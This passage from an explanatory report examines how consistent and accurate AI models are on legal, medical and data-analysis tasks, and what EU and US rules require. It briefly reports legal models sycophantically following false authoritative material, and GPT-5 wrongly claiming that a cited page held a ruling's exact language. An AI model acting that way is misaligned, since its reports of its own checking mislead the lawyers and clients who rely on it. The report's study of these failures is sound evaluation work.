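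Reading a printed term is easier than guessing a missing one, so these figures don't give an error rate for ordinary contract review. They do suggest that mistakes are more likely in unusual clauses, because a model may rely partly on what leases usually say.

Models can also rely too heavily on a document. According to *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), legal models tended to follow false material that looked authoritative, even when it conflicted with their background knowledge, and larger models were more prone to this. Medical models, in contrast, reliably benefited from verified sources.

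That is encouraging for a hospital that wants a model to apply its own protocol, as long as someone keeps the protocol up to date. It is less relevant to a model working from an unverified referral letter. A doctor also cannot replace a source by asking the model the same question repeatedly. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues described earlier, one specialised medical model gave a consistent but wrong answer to 23% of medical exam questions.

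### Questions on which experts disagree

A very consistent model can mislead when a question has no single right answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and models largely agreed when the grading rules covered a point. When the rules didn't cover it, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave grades that matched the majority's or came close.

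Someone who asked three of those models, chosen at random, would have a 59% chance of getting only the majority's reading, and might well conclude that the rule was clear. A lawyer needs to know about the other reading because the opposing side may argue for it.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but often varied less. They also tended to favour governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. If a professional asked such a model again, its answer would mostly lean the same way.

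Disagreement among people also limits what we can conclude from a model's score. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed between 51% and 81% of the time, depending on the question. On the two questions that divided people most, models agreed with people 48% and 54% of the time. When people are evenly split, a model can't agree with them much more than half the time.

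### One dataset, different slopes

Data analysis involves many small decisions that a report may never mention. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 years of records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models wrote programs, either in one go or in five steps, to combine the files, find reappointed people, calculate reappointment rates by department and year, and test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Four temperature settings and ten runs of each combination gave 480 attempts (GPT-5-mini ran only at its default temperature).

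The programs' output almost always had the right format, but the estimated relationship varied in size and even direction. Results also differed between runs at a temperature of zero. The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few decisions early in the analysis caused most of the variation. Some programs left out a file or misread the years. The programs also differed in how they treated missing department names, and when records were tied for first place, the sorting method determined which one counted as the original appointment.

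The differences in direction matter less because most runs, like the human analyst, found no statistically significant relationship, and small slopes in either direction can be noise. But a few of the one-step analyses could have led a reader to conclude that there was a real relationship.

People also reach different answers to the same question. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The tasks given to the teams and to the models are too different to tell whether people or models vary more.

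The models were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't run their programs, see the errors and try again, as current agents can. Gemini Flash 3 completed every one-step attempt but none of the five-step ones, because it got a file path wrong. An agent would probably have noticed that mistake, but it would be less likely to notice a questionable way of handling missing names, because that doesn't produce an error message.

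### Forty clauses

A high accuracy rate can still leave most documents with a mistake in them. Suppose a model reads each clause of a contract correctly with a probability of 0.97, and the contract has 40 clauses. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all of them correctly is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

Errors in a contract are often not independent, because one misunderstanding can affect several clauses. Suppose instead that the model reads nine contracts in ten perfectly, but in the tenth it ignores an unusual definition and misreads 12 of the 40 clauses. Its average accuracy per clause is still 97%:

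| | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with no errors | 30% | 90% |
| Average number of errors in a contract that has any | 1.7 | 12 |
| Chance of finding no errors in five complete contracts | 0.2% | 59% |
| Chance of finding no errors in one clause from each of 200 contracts | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The last two rows both describe a check of 200 clauses. A firm that tests a model on five complete contracts is more likely than not to miss the clustered errors entirely. Testing it on one clause from each of 200 contracts would almost certainly reveal them.

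A random check within one contract can also fail. If a special definition of "winter" affects only two of the 40 clauses, a lawyer who checks five at random will miss both 76% of the time (35/40 × 34/39). The lawyer would do better to start with the definitions and check every clause that uses a defined word.

In practice the user doesn't know whether the probability is 0.97 or much lower. The law professor Daniel Ho says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* that we know "surprisingly little" about how well legal AI systems perform and how likely they are to make mistakes.

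### What repeated answers tell a user

An answer that changes between runs needs checking, but a consistent answer can also be wrong. In an invented example with 100 yes-or-no questions, a model is always right on 70, always wrong on 10, and right half the time on the other 20. A single run gets 80 questions right on average, and repeated runs would not expose the 10 that the model always gets wrong.

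Now suppose the user asks each question three times. On the 20 uncertain questions, all three answers agree a quarter of the time, so five get through and half of those are right:

answers that agree: 70 + 5 + 10 = 85

right answers among them: 70 + 2.5 = 72.5, or 85%

The check sends 15 questions to a person and leaves 12.5 errors among the other 85, compared with 20 errors among all 100 without it. More runs would catch nearly all the uncertain questions, but the 10 consistent errors would remain, so accuracy among the answers that agree could not exceed 70/80, or 87.5%.

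Running a question three times will often miss occasional changes in a model's answer. If the model gives its less common answer 10% of the time, three runs will reveal a disagreement in 27% of cases and ten runs in 65%.

### A check that fits the stakes

If a tenant's adviser asks a model to find the heating clause in a lease, a single run is enough, because the adviser can read the clause and check that it is the right one. The adviser needs to do more than run the model once before telling the tenant to withhold rent.

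The easiest step is to add a sentence or two telling the model which source to use. For the lease, the user could tell the model to follow the lease's definitions even where they differ from ordinary usage, and to say so if the lease doesn't settle the question. This prevents misunderstandings about what the user wants, but the model may still not comply, as GPT-5.2's trouble with implausible passages showed.

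The user should also ask for the exact passage behind the answer and then find it in the document. Checking one clause this way takes about a minute and exposes invented quotations. Asking the model to check is not enough. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations with altered page numbers. In one example, GPT-5 responded that the cited page contained the "exact language" of a Supreme Court decision, although the passage was on a different page. The response may have been based on the famous decision as it appeared in the training data rather than on the text provided.

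Even when a quotation is genuine, the model may not have based its answer on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models name legal authorities more often than their verdicts depend on them, and that a model built for legal reasoning depended on them no more than general-purpose models did overall. The user therefore has to judge whether the quoted passage supports the answer and whether another clause changes that answer.

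When a mistake would be serious, it is worth asking the question again in fresh conversations and reversing it in at least one of them. For example, a reversed version might ask whether the landlord may leave the heating off on 10 October, and the answer should then be the opposite. Reversed questions are a demanding test, since negative wording and questions about disagreement caused many of the changed verdicts in the insurance study. A few extra runs cost little, but comparing long answers takes time, so it helps to ask for a one-line conclusion at the end of each.

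One of the runs should use another company's model. In the study of appeals, all three models changed their answers on only 24 of the 500 cases, and one model's stability on a case was little help in predicting the others'. Checking a second model can therefore give reason for doubt when repeated runs of the first do not. It helps less when a legal rule is unsettled but most models interpret it the same way.

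For data analysis, it is more useful to check how many records each run kept, what it did with missing values and how it broke ties before comparing the final numbers. If two runs kept different numbers of records, the analyst can decide which choice was right instead of averaging the two results.

Keeping a record allows someone else to find out why two answers differ, though it doesn't catch errors by itself. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo* recommends saving the exact model name, the date, the full prompt, the settings and the version of any documents the model searched. Users of a chat app can't see all of this, but they can save the conversation and the documents. *AIRepr* (2025) applies a similar idea to data analysis by testing whether someone else can reproduce a model's result from its description of the steps. Records may contain confidential material,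 so a firm has to store them securely.

Disagreements should go to a person who knows the subject, which is the most expensive step. The reviewer should read the source before the model's answers, because both answers may be well argued, as in the split appeals. If the reviewer concludes that the law itself is unsettled, the client should hear both readings. If a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, a person should also check answers on which all the runs agree.

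### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The companies that provide the systems are responsible for meeting this requirement, and must also state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

After a postponement in 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The list includes systems that help courts interpret facts and law, but not a law firm's ordinary contract review.

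Article 15 doesn't require a system to give the same answer twice, and it doesn't limit how often answers may differ. A system whose overall accuracy stays at 90% could arguably perform consistently even if it gets different questions wrong each day. A court that buys such a system should therefore ask the provider for results from repeated and reworded questions as well as the accuracy figure.

The voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closer to addressing repeatability. According to *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, NIST's risk framework calls for repeatable tests under conditions similar to actual use, and its guidance on generative AI recommends measuring and recording how much results vary. Providers don't promise identical answers. Anthropic's documentation says that identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature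 zero. Google Cloud offers a setting meant to make results repeatable, but only on a "best-effort" basis.

Courts have so far concentrated on invented citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing must vouch that its citations, quotations and descriptions of rulings are not fabricated. A lawyer could meet that requirement and still file an argument that a model supported in one run but would have rejected in the next.
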